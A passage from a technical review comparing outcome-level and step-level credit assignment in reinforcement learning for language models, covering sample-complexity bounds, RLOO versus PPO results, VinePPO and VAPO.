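Even a token-level method may have only one score per response to learn from. Jia and colleagues prove that, if the data has good coverage, learning from final scores instead of step scores increases the amount of data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the response length. Their procedure splits the stored data in two. It uses one half to find step rewards whose sums best match the final scores, then labels the other half with those rewards so that any step-level algorithm can learn from it.

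*AutoPSV* (2024) puts a similar idea into practice without hand-labelled steps. It trains a model to estimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed, with only the correctness of final answers as the training signal. A large enough fall in that estimate marks the first faulty step.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate the cost more precisely for stored data. It depends on how the steps determine the outcome:

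- If the outcome is the sum of H step rewards, learning a policy within ε of the best one takes on the order of H⁴/ε² responses. The known lower bound with step scores is of order H³/ε². Final scores therefore cost an extra factor of H, or about 20 for a 20-step task.
- If people compare pairs of responses by that sum, the number needed grows with H in the same way, apart from constants that depend on how noisy the comparisons are.
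- If the outcome is 1 only when every step succeeds, and 0 otherwise, the number needed can grow as 2^H. For 20 steps, their bound says that guaranteeing an expected shortfall below 1/8 can take more than 262,000 responses.

The extra factor of H is unavoidable even in a task with two actions per step and a completely predictable environment. It comes entirely from reducing H rewards to one number.

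Mathematics resembles the all-or-nothing case, since one uncorrected mistake usually makes the answer wrong. But Ren and Xie's lower bound relies on a dataset in which only a tiny fraction of the outcomes are informative. If a model instead gets each of 20 steps right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 36 per cent of its attempts succeed, so the final scores contain a lot of information about the steps. Step scores should matter most on problems that the model almost never solves.

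Ren and Xie express this with a coefficient that measures how much of the difference between two sets of step rewards disappears when only outcomes are visible. A second coefficient measures how much information the Bellman calculation loses. If both are moderate, the number of responses needed grows polynomially. These upper bounds apply to their algorithm, OPAC, which fits step rewards and evaluates policies pessimistically. They show what is possible with final scores, but don't guarantee anything for DPO, DRO or DQO.

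Developers who do create step scores have to choose a suitable quantity. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but that using Q-values can change it. Suppose a model chooses method L or R, then takes a second step that gives a final score of 0.9 or 0.7 after L, and 1 or 0 after R. If the policy used to calculate the rewards chooses at random, the Q-values of the methods are 0.8 and 0.5. Adding up the Q-values along each method's best route gives 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 for L and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for R, so training would favour L even though R can score higher. The advantages add up to 0.25 for L and 0.35 for R, so training would correctly favour R.

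Human step labels can help when people can afford them. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found that a verifier trained on such labels did about 8 per cent better than one trained on final answers. The verifier judged candidate solutions, which is different from training a policy. In DQO's test, automatically generated step scores added half a point or less.

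### Preference tuning without token values

Online experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can add or remove token values while the policy keeps generating its own data. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference tuning doesn't need token values. A fine-tuned model already gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens at each position, so its updates are less noisy than those of a model learning from scratch. Reducing the noise further with a critic isn't worth the bias the critic adds.

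Two tests of PPO supported this view. Lowering λ from 1 to 0, which made the updates depend more on the critic, steadily reduced the reward. Clipping was active less than 5 per cent of the time, and removing it did no harm.

Their preferred method is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓. These are 4/3 times each reward's difference from the whole group's mean, so RLOO is close to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Lambert explains that leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, and that in practice the two methods differ mainly in clipping and in how they apply the KL penalty.

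Ahmadian and colleagues tested models of about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's response to the one in the dataset.

| Method | Action | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a value network | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
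| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | Whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses | Whole response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | Whole response | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The second and third rows are the most useful comparison. Both methods use one response per prompt and no clipping, but one learns a value for every position and the other subtracts a running average of past rewards. The running-average method, which is simpler, did as well or slightly better on all three tests.

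RLOO's much larger lead over PPO is harder to interpret because RLOO sampled four responses to each prompt. PPO also seems to have trained badly. Responses from its Llama dialogue model averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO.

These results agree with ShiQ's tests on dialogue, where training on whole responses worked as well as training on tokens. But these results don't settle the question for reasoning, because Ahmadian and colleagues didn't test mathematics or rewards for intermediate steps.

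### Better value estimates for reasoning

*VinePPO* (2024) reaches a different conclusion for mathematics. It reports that PPO's value network performs poorly in practice and examines the effect of better estimates. Text generation can restart from any point, so VinePPO samples several completions of each partial solution and uses their average reward as an unbiased estimate in place of the value network.

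VinePPO consistently beat PPO and methods without credit assignment on several sets of mathematics problems. Since VinePPO is PPO with a different way of estimating values, this is good evidence that knowing where a solution went wrong helps training. But the estimates take a lot of sampling. Drawing ten completions from each of ten steps adds 100 completions per response, and an estimated success rate near one half still has a standard error of about 0.16, which is small enough to detect a serious error but not a slightly worse step.

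*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the value network and improves its training. It makes seven changes to PPO, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it scored higher on AIME 2024 than models trained with GRPO or DAPO.

The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes two problems that VAPO and an earlier method, VC-PPO, try to fix. Engineers usually initialise the value network from a reward model, which gives biased values early in training, so VC-PPO pretrains the network. The final reward can also fade over long responses, so VC-PPO uses different λ values for the value network and the policy, and VAPO adjusts λ to the response's length.

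VAPO shows that PPO with a well-trained critic can beat strong critic-free methods on long reasoning. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from token values, because some of its seven changes to PPO concern exploration. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) questions how accurate the critic can be on long chains of reasoning and how the seven changes interact, but its analysis is theoretical.

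The 2026 experiments on critics help reconcile the RLOO results with those for VinePPO and VAPO. Wei and colleagues found that critics helped most with small batches, as we would expect if token values mainly reduce noise. The results for SAO and in *Hista and Numca* suggest that the critic also has to be well trained.

The case for token or step values is strongest in long agent tasks. Each attempt takes a lot of compute, so batches tend to be small, and one score covers many decisions. PPO's lead over GRPO on terminal tasks fits this explanation. Step rewards could help for the same reason, as long as the policy doesn't learn to exploit them.

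Almost all of this evidence comes from critics trained on fresh or nearly fresh responses. A critic in PPO learns from the current policy's mistakes, and new samples soon reveal wrong estimates. The value networks in DQO and OREO have to use responses from an earlier model to estimate how well a changing policy will do. It is therefore easier to show that good critics help PPO than to show that DQO or OREO can learn equally good values from stored data.
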